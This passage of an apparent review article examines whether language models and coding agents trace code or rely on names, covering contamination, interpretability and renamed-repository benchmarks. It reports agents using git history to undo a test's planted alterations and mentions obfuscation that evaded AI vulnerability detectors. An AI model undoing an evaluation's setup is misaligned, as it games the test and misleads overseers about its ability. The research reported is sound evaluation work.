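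Models can memorise benchmarks on the necessary scale. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, a few solved test questions to continue. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other questions and answers from the same test, reproducing 96% of the HumanEval problems and their official solutions, including a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. The study didn't include CRUXEval or any OpenAI model, so it shows only that such memorisation is possible.

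However, ordinary memorisation does not easily explain the results with the changed prompt. If GPT-5.2 had memorised the output for each program and input, it should still have recalled at least some of them with new instructions above the program. Its accuracy should then have stayed higher on the original inputs than on the new ones, but the two were almost identical. Contamination can explain this only if recall depended on the exact prompt, which could have happened if the model had trained on the benchmark's questions in their published format.

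Another possibility is that GPT-5.2 may have reasoned at length when the researchers ran the original questions, but not in the other tests. All its drops would then have the same cause, because they are all measured from its score on the original questions. That score, 99%, is about what GPT-5.2 should get with reasoning, since GPT-5 Nano scored 97%. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and Spiess and colleagues describe using the default settings throughout, but it would fit the scores at least as well as contamination does.

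Repeating the original questions with reasoning set to "none" would help settle this. If GPT-5.2 scores 99% again while producing hardly any tokens, contamination becomes much more likely. If it scores below 80%, the first baseline was the problem. Repeating the renamed questions at medium effort would then show how much names matter when the model can reason before answering. Nobody seems to have published either rerun.

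One small experiment gives a reason to doubt that renaming alone lowers GPT-5.2's score. *INDUCTION* (2026) replaced the symbols in 30 logic problems with invented words such as `Blorp` and `Wump`. GPT-5.2 solved 20 problems before the change and 22 after, while Gemini 3 went from 12 to 10. The original symbols were single letters such as P and Q, so the change removed no helpful meaning. But if unfamiliar names alone could lower GPT-5.2's score by 23 points, the drop would probably have shown up here.

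### Diagnosing a drop on `count_above`

Suppose a model does well on `count_above` and badly on the misleading version, `sum_below`. The tester should first choose a new input for which each likely mistake gives a different answer. The list [25, 4, 11, 30, 9, 15, 7, 12] with the limit 10 works well:

| Answer | How the model probably got it |
|---|---|
| 5 | It traced the code correctly |
| 20 | It followed both words of `sum_below` and added 4, 9 and 7 |
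| 3 | It trusted "below" and counted those three numbers |
| 93 | It trusted "sum" and added the numbers above 10 |
| 2 | It repeated the answer to the original input, [3, 8, 5, 9] with the limit 5 |
| 4 or 6 | It lost count |
| No answer | It ran out of tokens |

The tester needs many functions built in the same way, each with its published input and a new input. Here are some invented results. The third column counts only answers that follow the misleading names completely, such as 20.

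| Names, input and reasoning budget | Correct | Name-implied answer | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, published input, small | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Original, new input, small | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Neutral, new input, small | 86% | 1% | 13% |
| Misleading, new input, small | 74% | 12% | 14% |
| Neutral, new input, large | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Misleading, new input, large | 95% | 1% | 4% |

The model's score fell 24 points between the first row and the fourth. New inputs account for 8 of those points, which suggests the model was recalling answers, if the new inputs take no more steps than the published ones. The evidence for recall would be stronger if the model also gave the old answers to the new inputs, an error Le and colleagues counted in their memory test. Removing the helpful names lowered the score by another 4 points. Misleading names lowered it by 12 more, and nearly all of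 the added errors were the answers the names implied, which is good evidence that the names misled the model.

With the larger budget, misleading names lowered the score by only 1 point compared with neutral ones. This model can trace the code and ignore the names, but doesn't when it has to answer quickly. A tester who reported only the drop from 98% to 74% would miss that.

The tester should run every row with at least two prompts, and repeat the first row at the end to check that the baseline is stable. The test report should also name the reasoning setting, because "default" isn't a fixed amount of reasoning. OpenAI notes in its current documentation that the supported settings depend on the model.

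### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also look for causes in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer from scratch to find out whether it could learn to follow variables. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most language models. Each 17-line program mixed assignments such as `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q` with irrelevant ones. The last line named a variable up to four steps from a number, and the model had to give its value. The variable names were single letters, so they gave no hint of the answer.

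The model learned in three stages. At first it guessed numbers and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned a shortcut of favouring numbers in the first two lines, which raised its accuracy to 56% because the answer was often there. Finally, it learned to follow the chain of assignments, and its accuracy passed 99.9%.

To see how the finished model did this, the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a program with a different starting number. If the model's answer changed to match the new number, those activations must have held the value. In most programs, the value moved along the chain from variable to variable. But when the answer was in the first line, the model often still used a more direct route left over from its shortcut. It had built the general method on top of the shortcut and used the general method where the shortcut would fail.

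A model can therefore have both a sound method and a shortcut. If large language models do something similar with names, a wrong answer on renamed code might mean that the model used the shortcut even though it could have traced the program. The experiment shows that this is possible, but it used a model with 38 million parameters trained only on toy programs, so it can't show that this happens in GPT-5.2.

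A model can also calculate the right answer but give a wrong one. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 2024 model, on pairs of programs that did the same calculation, one with a loop and the other with the steps written out. They trained a simple classifier to read the answer from the model's activations at each layer, or stage of processing. They then tested whether the model's later layers could produce the answer from the same activations without access to the code.

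The classifier could detect the answer about 11 layers before the model could use it. The two forms of a program followed similar paths until the classifier could detect the answer, and separated only afterwards. Some failures may therefore happen after the model has found the answer. The study rewrote loops and didn't compare different kinds of names, so a similar experiment with `sum_below` would be needed to find out whether misleading names affect the model early or late.

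Abdelsalam and colleagues used patching, which swaps activations, to study conflicts between words and code. In the early layers, the activations that changed the answer were at the altered word or piece of code. In the middle layers they were at a few other tokens, and in the late layers they were near the end of the prompt. This shows where the conflicting information travelled, but not why the words so often affected the answer more than the code did.

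If a model still has a sound method after renaming, it might be possible to switch that method back on. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha tried this with type prediction in StarCoderBase, an open model from 2023. They edited programs until the model's prediction became wrong. In one case, changing `config` to `__tmp0` made it predict a type called `Repository` instead of a dictionary. They then averaged the difference in activations between the original and edited programs, and added this average to the model's activations as it read other edited programs. As a control, they added a random set of numbers instead.

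| Edit to the Python programs | Corrected by steering | Corrected by random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| New names for types | 90% | 10% |
| New names for variables | 24% | 17% |

The table gives the results for the 1-billion-parameter version. The 7-billion-parameter version did about as well, with 84% for types and 20% for variables. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the model has a reliable way to predict types and fails because it no longer recognises the task. The results support this well for renamed types. For renamed variables, steering did only 7 points better than random numbers, so most of those errors probably have another cause, such as the loss of evidence from the original variable names.

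### Wrong names in reconstructed code

A model can also write a misleading name without being misled by it. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, a case study by Luis Guzmán Lorenzo from March and April 2026, gives an example. One of its two JavaScript programs simulated a diagram whose points push each other apart. Guzmán Lorenzo renamed the repulsion force `attraction` and the damping that slows the points `amplification`. An obfuscation tool then scrambled the program and encoded its names, and Claude Opus 4.6 had to turn the result back into readable code.

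Opus 4.6 kept wrong names in all eight basic runs with this program and in all five with a route-finding program. However, in 15 of 17 runs it described the calculation correctly in the same response, which suggests that the wrong names did not come from a serious misreading. For instance, it would write `attraction` in the code beside a comment about the strength of the repulsion.

Other results also point to copying. The model kept the name `combustion` as often as `attraction`, although repulsion is much harder to mistake for combustion. When asked for a fresh implementation, the model used `attraction` in only one of five runs and `amplification` in none. It also corrected wrong names in unobfuscated code.

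Keeping the wrong names can be right when the task is to recover a program, because the user usually wants the names its author used, and here the author's names were wrong. That reason doesn't apply to 12 of the runs. In three of them the prompt asked only for readable code, and in the other nine it also told the model to check the names. Opus 4.6 kept the wrong names in all 12. In those nine runs it failed to do what the prompt asked, but that doesn't show that it misunderstood the calculation.

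The evidence for copying isn't conclusive, though. Guzmán Lorenzo judged the comments alone and knew which names were wrong. Both programs also use well-known algorithms, so Opus 4.6 may have recognised the type of program and described how such programs normally work, without reading the code closely.

A better test would use an unfamiliar program and ask for a number as well as the code. In the simulation, the tester could place two points close together and ask the model where they will be after one step. If the model writes `attraction` but correctly calculates that the points move apart, it has copied the name. If it calculates that they move together, it has misread the program.

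## Testing coding agents on renamed repositories

Most of the tests described so far give a model a short program and a question about it. Developers also use models as coding agents, which work in a whole repository, the files that make up a software project. A program called a scaffold runs the model's commands and returns the results, so the agent can search, open and edit files, and run tests.

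In a repository, names help an agent find code as well as interpret it. If a bug report says that `count_above` returns the wrong number, the agent has to find the function before it can read it, and the quickest way is to search for its name. But names matter less for interpretation when the agent can check its guesses by running the code. An agent that assumes the misleadingly named `sum_below` returns a sum can call it with [3, 8, 5, 9] and 5, get 2 instead of 3, and correct itself. A misleading name may therefore add a few steps without changing the agent's answer, so the tester has to record effort as well as success.

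### Names as search cues

*LARGER* (2026) reports that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode rely on keyword tools such as grep, which lists every line containing a given text. In *From Finding to Fixing* (2026), Shi, Yang and Chen read through 40 runs in which agents repaired bugs without being told where to look. In 30 runs the agent began by searching for a name from the bug report or failing test. In seven it first opened a file that the report pointed to, and in three it guessed the name of a class from the name of a test. But in 38 runs the agent went on to inspect tests, function calls or other code, and in 13 of those this changed its view of where the bug was.

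In *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this reliance on names the keyword shortcut. They wrote 25 queries that describe code only by its structure, such as functions with more than 15 parameters, and leading search tools did far worse on them. But most bug reports do contain names, and it is sensible to use them. A tester who renames the code therefore needs to put the new names in the bug report too. Otherwise the agent will search for the old name, `count_above`, and find nothing, which reveals little about how well it understands code.

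### SchrodingerRepo

Chen, Yang and colleagues took this precaution in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (September 2026). Their framework, SchrodingerRepo, alters the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports and requests) from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a task if its changes make certain failing tests pass without breaking others.

The framework makes four kinds of change. It rewords the issue, renames the project's own files, classes, functions and variables, reorders definitions within a file, and rewrites the code around the bug in a different form. It renames by placing a translator between the agent and the original repository. The translator splits each name into words and replaces each word the same way everywhere, so `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`. It converts the agent's commands back to the original names before they run. It leaves Python's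 built-in names and those of outside libraries unchanged.

All the agents used mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold that lets a model type commands. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025 and the other models from 2026. Each task had three altered versions, and the table gives averages.

| Alteration | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: tasks solved | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
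| Reworded issue | 0 points | 0 | −2.0 |
| New names | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| Reordered definitions | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Rewritten code | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |
| Actions per task, new names only | +63% | +33% | +112% |
| Actions per task, all four | +62% | +76% | +116% |

Of the four alterations, new names harmed every model the most, and they increased effort by a much larger percentage than they reduced success. With all four alterations, 82% to 84% of the extra actions went to exploring the repository rather than editing or testing. Agents explore a lot in any run, so the share in the original runs would be a useful comparison. GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched more files. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran many small experiments, which may be why its performance fell the least.

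One task was to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, that overwrote users' own `get_FOO_display()` methods. In the original repository, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` and went straight to the right file. In the altered one, where the method's name followed the pattern `render_%s_label`, it listed directories, read tests and configuration files, and built a small example to reproduce the bug. It took 217 actions instead of 37 but ended with the same fix, so it could understand the renamed code once it had found it.

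The new names are of several kinds. Django's `fields` directory became `entries`, which is close to a synonym, but another new name, `LedgerSuite`, suggests accounting. Testing neutral names and natural alternatives separately would help show why the scores fell.

The translator may also hide part of the effect. It converts a new name back only if it has already shown that name to the agent. If other words pass through unchanged, an agent that remembers Django could search for `QuerySet` and still get results from the original files. The tester should log every time the agent uses an old name it has not been shown, since this is direct evidence of recall.

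In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) renamed parts of a programming library and recorded whether agents used the new name, the old one, both, or an invented one. With five renamed items, agents used 30% of the new names correctly. With ten or nineteen, they used 18% correctly, and the share of items for which they mixed old and new names rose from 8% to 39%. Counting failed tests would not have shown which of these mistakes the agents made.

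### Lost familiarity or added difficulty

Chen and colleagues argue that their agents did worse because they had lost familiar cues, not because the tasks had become harder. The researchers first tested what the models had memorized by revealing each issue a little at a time, without the repository. Every model showed clear signs of having seen more than 65% of the tasks, and for more than 18% it reproduced details of the fix or its tests.

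They then gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 19 (17.27%) both with the original repositories and with all four alterations. It needed only 8% more actions on the altered versions, compared with 76% more on the older benchmark. If the alterations themselves made tasks harder, they should have made these tasks harder too.

However, nineteen successes are too few to settle this. On SWE-bench Verified, the alterations lowered the log-odds of success by 0.46, and the same fall on the new tasks would have meant only about six fewer successes. If the model tried each task once and the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about 11 tasks either way. The contrast in effort is better evidence. Chen and colleagues also found that effort rose more in old, widely used repositories, as expected if familiarity matters.

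The older benchmark could provide a sharper test. If lost familiarity is the cause, renaming should lower a model's scores more on tasks it remembers than on those it doesn't. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score fell the most, from 56.7% to 42.3%, and the researchers ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization. This fits their explanation, but they would also have to run Gemini on the other 200 tasks to tell whether the tasks or the model caused the larger drop.

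A model's familiarity with a repository can also be legitimate knowledge. The model may have memorized the fix for a particular bug, which would make the test invalid, or it may only have learned that Django's field classes are in `django/db/models/fields`, which an experienced Django developer would also know.

### Decoys and many variants

*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, August 2026) introduces a small programming language for describing a range of altered repositories, from which a tester can draw as many random examples as needed. The paper's 14 transformations include swapping the branches of an `if` statement, unrolling loops and inserting code that never runs. Only one renames anything, and it is limited to certain local variables, so the results are weak evidence about renaming and the study is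 more useful for its methods.

The researchers checked the transformations by applying each one everywhere it would fit in three large Python projects, which have about 43,000 tests in total. Every test gave the same result as before. The researchers also ran each task's own tests on every altered repository before giving it to an agent.

Two of the transformations plant decoys for agents that search by keyword. The model under test first lists the method names and quoted texts in the issue. The program then adds methods with those names that do nothing, or unused variables that hold those texts. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a word from the issue and was misled by several of these variables. Unlike renaming, which tests whether an agent can manage without a familiar term, a decoy leaves the real name in place and tests whether the agent can judge its search results.

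When there were too many decoys, agents often noticed and used git, a tool that records a project's history, to restore the original code. The researchers limited the number of files with decoys, but MiniMax M2.5 still found the alterations in the latest entry of one project's history and undid them. Anyone who renames the files themselves should remove the history or rewrite it with the new names.

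Each agent attempted 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, 20 times in the original repository and once in each of 20 variants. The agents used four models, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and, from 2026, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B, each with two scaffolds. This made 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and 17,280 runs. Success rates were lower in the variants for 13 combinations, by at most 6.7 percentage points. Six of these drops were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant change.

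The same model could be much more robust with one scaffold than with another. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen's score fell by 0.2 points with mini-SWE-agent and by 5.2 with OpenCode. Results from a single scaffold therefore apply only to that agent and can't be generalized to the model.

Mahmud and colleagues also conclude that the harm is concentrated in a few tasks, but this is less certain. Of 432 single-task comparisons, only 14 had a 95% interval that excluded zero, and some of those were improvements. Chance could produce about 22 such results, though these intervals are conservative when nearly every run succeeds.

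The same study explains why one variant per task is a weak measure. Suppose a tester draws *N* variants of a task and runs the agent *K* times on each. The variance of the estimated success rate is

*σ*²/*N* + *ν*/(*NK*)

where *σ*² is how much the chance of success varies between variants and *ν* is the average variance between runs on the same variant. Imagine an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on half the variants and 30% on the other half, for a true average of 60%. Then *σ*² is 0.09 and *ν* is 0.15. Twenty variants with one run each give a standard error of 11 points. One variant with 20 runs gives 31 points, and the tester will see a figure near 90% or near 30%, neither of which is right.

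Averaging over many tasks helps, as long as they don't all share one renaming. If Django had a single set of new names and one of them made an important file hard to find, every Django task that needed the file would be harder. SchrodingerRepo usually avoids this by renaming a project differently for each task.

### Separating finding from understanding

The tester can separate the two by telling the agent where the bug is. This takes four conditions, shown here with invented results:

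| | Agent must find the code | Agent receives the location |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 60% | 64% |
| New names | 48% | 61% |

Renaming lowers the agent's score by 12 points when it has to search for the relevant code and by 3 when it doesn't, so difficulty finding the code accounts for about 9 of the 12 points. The remaining 3 could reflect trouble understanding it. Repeating the test without letting the agent run code would show how much running code helps it overcome misleading names.

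The fault location given to an agent should come from the accepted fix, because automatic tools for locating faults make mistakes. When Shi and colleagues gave agents the output of six such tools, success rates fell slightly in 17 of 18 comparisons. Without that output, agents opened a correct file in 89–99% of runs. So in repositories with their original names, failing to find the right file is seldom why agents fail. Accurate locations did, however, cut token use by up to 39%.

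An agent can know where a bug is without knowing what is wrong. *Beyond Localization* (2026) supplied the true location to three repair systems, and the best result rose to only 129 of 300 tasks. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), between 59% and 81% of failed attempts had still changed the right file. In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a test reproducing the bug helped agents more than the bug's location did. The gap between the benefit of the location and that of other information is widest in *SWE-sweep* (2026), where agents have to discover bugs without any report. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 19% of the bugs when it knew which lines to change, and 75% when it had information from the original reports. A renaming test should therefore keep the full issue in all four conditions and add only the location.

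Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *RepoMirage*. They renamed the file that needed fixing, placed near-copies beside it, routed imports through extra files and moved constant values elsewhere. Average success across eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the number of files the models opened rose from about 5 to 13. These changes add real steps, which renaming alone does not, so part of the drop must come from the extra work.

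The researchers also set separate puzzles about the altered structure. In one kind, the agent had to work out which file the program actually uses. GPT-5 (August 2025) solved 36% of these, and 61% when given a summary of how the repository had changed and what each altered file did. In another kind, it had to restore a missing link in a chain of imports, and the summary raised its success rate from 11% to 82%. Some improvement was to be expected, because the summary comes close to giving the answer. GPT-5's 61% success rate at picking the right file, even with the summary, is more surprising and suggests that finding the information was not its only problem.

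### What a human baseline would need

Professional developers also search for names, read documentation, run tests and use debuggers. Shi and colleagues cite research estimating that finding the fault takes more than half of debugging time. The experiments on short programs left out nearly all of this work, so they can't show how much renaming would slow a developer who first has to find the code, or how much tools would help.

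None of the studies of altered repositories described here tested people on the same tasks as the agents. The human reviewers for SchrodingerRepo checked 100 examples of each alteration to confirm that it hadn't changed the task, but they didn't try to solve the tasks themselves.

A small baseline could use 25 professional developers. Each would attempt four different tasks, two with original names and two with new ones. They would need their usual search tools, debugger and tests, but no AI assistant or web access, since a web search could reveal the original project. The documentation for the renamed tasks would also need the new names. Agents should get the same files and restrictions, partly because they rely heavily on documentation. Mohammadi and colleagues found that agents followed a written standard in all 39 trials where it contradicted the code.

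The main measure should be the time each attempt takes. With 50 attempts under each kind of name, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a 40% slowdown, if the logarithm of the time has a standard deviation of 0.6 after allowing for differences between developers and tasks. The agents in SchrodingerRepo needed 62–116% more actions, so the study should detect a similar slowdown in people. The success rate would have to change by about 28 percentage points to be detected as reliably. Screen recordings would show when each developer first opened the right file, so the time spent finding the code could be separated from the time spent fixing it.

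Some of the developers should already know the project. If new names slow Django's contributors much more than they slow newcomers, then unfamiliar names hurt people's performance too, and a similar loss in an agent is not a weakness specific to models. Detecting a 40% gap between the two groups would take about 100 developers.

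## Deciding when a drop counts as a failure of reasoning

A model may still do worse when names are misleading after a tester has checked the renamed programs and ruled out other causes of a lower score. Researchers disagree about whether this is a failure of reasoning, largely because they disagree about how a good reader should use names.

### Four standards

The strictest standard is invariance, which requires answers to stay the same after renaming because renaming doesn't change a program's behaviour. If a reader's answers do change, at least some of them can't have come from that behaviour. Le and colleagues take this view in *When Names Disappear* but relax it for summaries, which they expect to get worse without names because names carry the programmer's intent. They are surprised only that output prediction gets worse as well.

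Another standard is calibrated use, under which a model should treat names as evidence but follow the code when the two conflict. Shen and colleagues defend this standard, arguing that names in ordinary code usually match what the code does, so a model that uses them has learned something true. A model fails the standard if it relies too much on names when they are missing or wrong. Shen and colleagues compare this overreliance to shortcut learning, in which a model passes ordinary tests by using a feature that is unreliable under other conditions.

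Under a human-relative standard, a model fails only where it does worse than comparable people under comparable conditions. A mistake we would excuse in a programmer shouldn't prove that a model can't reason. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is right to excuse people's errors in grammar but count those of models. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le and colleagues also use people as the reference point. They worry about models that do well on standard tasks but break "under transformations humans can still reason through".

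The practical standard counts only errors on code that occurs in real work. Le-Cong and colleagues argue for this standard in program repair, because working on failures that nobody will encounter takes effort away from failures that matter. They cite MHM, an attack on code models whose altered programs developers rated an average of 1.86 out of 5 for naturalness.

### Four verdicts on `count_above`

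Suppose a model predicts the output of `count_above` for the list [3, 8, 4, 9, 7] and the limit 5, then summarises the function in one line. With the original names, it correctly answers 3 and writes "counts the values above a limit". After renaming, it usually gives the answers in this table.

| Answer after renaming | Strict invariance | Calibrated use | Human-relative | Practical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
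| `func1`, output: 2 | Failure | Poor tracing, but no misuse of names | Undecided, because the student data are too imprecise | Matters for code that has lost its names |
| `sum_below`, output: 7 | Failure | Failure, if the model had room to trace the code | Undecided, because the student data are too imprecise | Matters where false names are common |
| `func1`, summary: "adds 1 to a variable for each item larger than the second input" | Failure, because the summary no longer gives the purpose | Acceptable, though "counts" would be better | Probably acceptable, since nonsense names also harmed novices' knowledge of a program's function | Matters to people who need such code explained |
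| `sum_below`, summary: "adds up the prices below a floor" | Failure | Failure | Possibly acceptable, since names misled two of four professionals about `replaceChars` | Serious if the user won't check the code |

The verdicts differ most on the summary of `func1`, which is accurate but describes the steps instead of the purpose. A good reader could still have inferred that this function counts. In other programs, the purpose may be impossible to recover. The renamed Minesweeper class, for example, could have been for something other than a game. Strict invariance would then require the model to supply information that the renaming had removed, so it is a reasonable standard only for questions that can be answered from the renamed code.

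For those questions, calibrated use and strict invariance require the same thing of any reader who has enough time to trace the code. The two standards differ when the reader has to answer quickly.

### How much weight a name deserves

A reader can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to trust a name. After the reader sees some evidence, the odds that a claim is true are the earlier odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

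Suppose 95% of function names are truthful. Before reading the body of `sum_below`, the odds are 19 to 1 that it adds up low prices. To keep the example simple, assume the only alternative is that it counts high ones. A reader skims the body and gets the impression that it counts. If skimming gives the right impression 80% of the time, the odds that the name is right become

19 × 0.20/0.80 = 4.75

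This is a probability of about 83%, so the hurried reader should still believe the name. Now suppose the reader traces the code carefully, using a method that is right 99.9% of the time:

19 × 0.001/0.999 ≈ 0.019

The probability that the name is right is now about 2%. In this simple model, the reader should trust the code over the name whenever their reading of the code is more reliable than names are. Code that determines the answer should therefore outweigh any name, as long as the reader has the time and skill to follow it.

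Tracing every function takes a lot of work, and a reader with limited effort can do nearly as well by using names to decide where to look closely:

| Method | Share of ordinary functions traced carefully | Correct on ordinary code | Correct when every name is misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the name | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Skim the code and ignore the name | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Skim the code, and trace it if it seems to contradict the name | 23% | 99% | 80% |
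| Trace everything | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The figures for skimming and then tracing come from counting the functions where the skim conflicts with the name, because the reader traces only those. Out of 100 ordinary functions, the skim conflicts with 19 truthful names and 4 false ones, so the reader traces 23. The reader misses one other false name when skimming, which causes nearly all the remaining error.

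This is a sensible way to read ordinary code, yet the reader's score would fall from 99% to 80% on a test in which every name is misleading. That drop doesn't by itself show that the reader's trust in names is badly calibrated. But the reader should adjust after learning that the names are unreliable. If half of them are false, the odds that a name is right start at 1 to 1, and the same hurried skim makes the code four times as likely to be right as the name. A tester can therefore check calibration by telling readers how often the names are false and seeing whether they then rely less on names. The warnings that Shen and colleagues gave their models closed only part of the gap.

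If a function's body is in another file, the code provides no evidence for or against its name, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that the name is accurate stays at 95%. But when nearby code made a variable's type clear, models mostly followed the code, as they should.

### When content conflicts with logic

Psychologists have long studied a similar problem in how people judge arguments. People readily accept that if all students read, and some readers write essays, then some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept that if all students read, and some readers are professors, then some students are professors. Both arguments have the same invalid form, so people are judging them partly by whether the conclusion is believable, which is called a content effect.

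In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the same new problems to people and to models from 2022 and 2023, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Both people and models judged arguments more accurately when going by believability would also have given the right answer. On an easier task, with questions such as which is smaller if puddles are bigger than seas, accuracy was high and content had no detectable effect on it.

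The researchers also used the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Suppose the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and the cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The right choice is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but people often choose D and 3. They tend to do better with familiar rules, such as a minimum drinking age. In this experiment, people as a whole did no better than chance. The slowest 15% beat chance, but only with realistic rules. Models also tended to do better with realistic rules.

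Lampinen and colleagues use these results to question the assumption that real reasoning ignores content. They suggest that models may show the effect because they copied people's mistakes from their training text, or because they learned that believable conclusions are usually right. Only the second explanation would support the case for calibrated use, and the experiments don't show which is correct.

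More recent models have the same bias, but it depends heavily on whether they reason before answering. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, had models judge whether arguments were valid. These are the scores of Qwen3-14B, from 2025, when it answered directly:

| Argument | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
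| Valid | 97.3% correct | 60.9% correct |
| Invalid | 90.8% correct | 97.1% correct |

The researchers measured the content effect as the average advantage when the truth of the conclusion pointed to the right answer:

((97.3 − 60.9) + (97.1 − 90.8))/2 ≈ 21 points

When the model wrote out its reasoning first, this fell to 1.4 points. The model could judge the arguments well but often didn't when it had to answer immediately.

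Qwen3-14B erred mostly by rejecting valid arguments with false conclusions, while the main human error in earlier research was accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. People and models can therefore have content effects of similar size but make different mistakes, and the same could be true of misleading names.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a possible cause inside the models. The activation pattern that separated "valid" from "invalid" was similar to the one that separated "true" from "false", and adding the "true" pattern could change a model's verdict to "valid". A tester could look for a similar overlap between a model's activations for what a function's name suggests and those for what its code does.

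### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the distinction with babies. They drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, but they stare longer at objects that seem to float. This suggests that they do know objects fall, and drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

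A drop in performance after renaming may not reflect a lack of competence. To find out whether it does, Firestone recommends giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. In the output prediction task, the students had pencil and paper, while GPT-5.2 apparently had no reasoning budget at its default setting. A fairer test would give the model one or have people answer in their heads.

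People and models also need comparable instructions and practice. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe an example in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. An earlier study had found that people were better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. A renaming study that gives practice questions only to people could underestimate the models in the same way.

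The hard part is deciding which of a model's limits to excuse. Millière and Rathkopf excuse those that are separate from the ability being tested, and describe a dispute over which limits those are. Models did worse on letter puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" when the alphabet was scrambled. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly.

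A model that miscopies strings such as `lIl1` may have only a copying problem. But output prediction tests whether a model can keep track of what each variable holds. If testers excused errors in that too, no result could count as a failure. Anyone who blames a drop on some other limit should name that limit and show that removing it restores the score.

Some differences between people and networks remain after a fair comparison. Firestone describes image-recognition networks that could hardly learn to judge whether two shapes were the same, even though they chose between the same two answers as people. People learned one version of the task from six examples, while the best network was not reliably above chance after a million.

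Human performance needs to be judged with the same care. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. Human scores also depend on who is tested and under what conditions. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured how well people solve a set of abstract puzzles, notes that its averages reflect how online workers perform at a particular rate of pay. Similarly, the students' scores on renamed code reflect how undergraduates perform with about six minutes per question.

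### Why a tool may need a higher standard

One objection to the human-relative standard is that a reliable tool should do better than a hurried student. The students got only 38% of the answers right when names were misleading, and a code reviewer that matched them would be useless. Many developers may also rely on the same model, so one misleading name could cause the same mistake in many projects. A team of human reviewers is less likely to make identical mistakes.

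This is a good reason to demand more reliability from tools, but it doesn't show whether a model reasons. A calculator is very reliable without reasoning, and a student who reasons can still be unreliable. Firestone also separates building useful machines from asking how closely they resemble people.

The practical standard requires knowing how often a problem occurs. The added error is roughly the drop in accuracy multiplied by the share of code affected. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, from 2025, lost 12 percentage points of accuracy when names were misleading. If 1% of the functions it reads have such names, it will make about 0.12 more errors per 100 functions. If it reads deliberately disguised code in which half the functions have such names, it will make about 6 more. Shen and colleagues caution that their results don't estimate how often models fail in real projects, and the same is true of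 most renaming tests.

### Is unnatural code a fair test?

Le-Cong and colleagues object that unnatural code distorts results, and it did make the repair tools they tested look weaker than they were. But when the researchers counted only natural changes, most of the drop remained for five of the seven tools.

Unnatural code is also useful because it separates a function's name from its behaviour, which normally match. For example, a function called `sum_below` that counts high prices is as odd as a puddle bigger than a sea, and useful for the same reason.

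Security analysts also work with unnatural code every day, reading programs whose authors have removed or falsified the names. Attackers can also design code to fool a model. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* cites CoTDeceptor, which used several stages of obfuscation to get past AI vulnerability detectors that reason before answering.

Unnatural names are therefore a fair way to test whether a model can work from the code alone, but the results give a poor estimate of how often it will fail for an ordinary developer.

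### What passing shows

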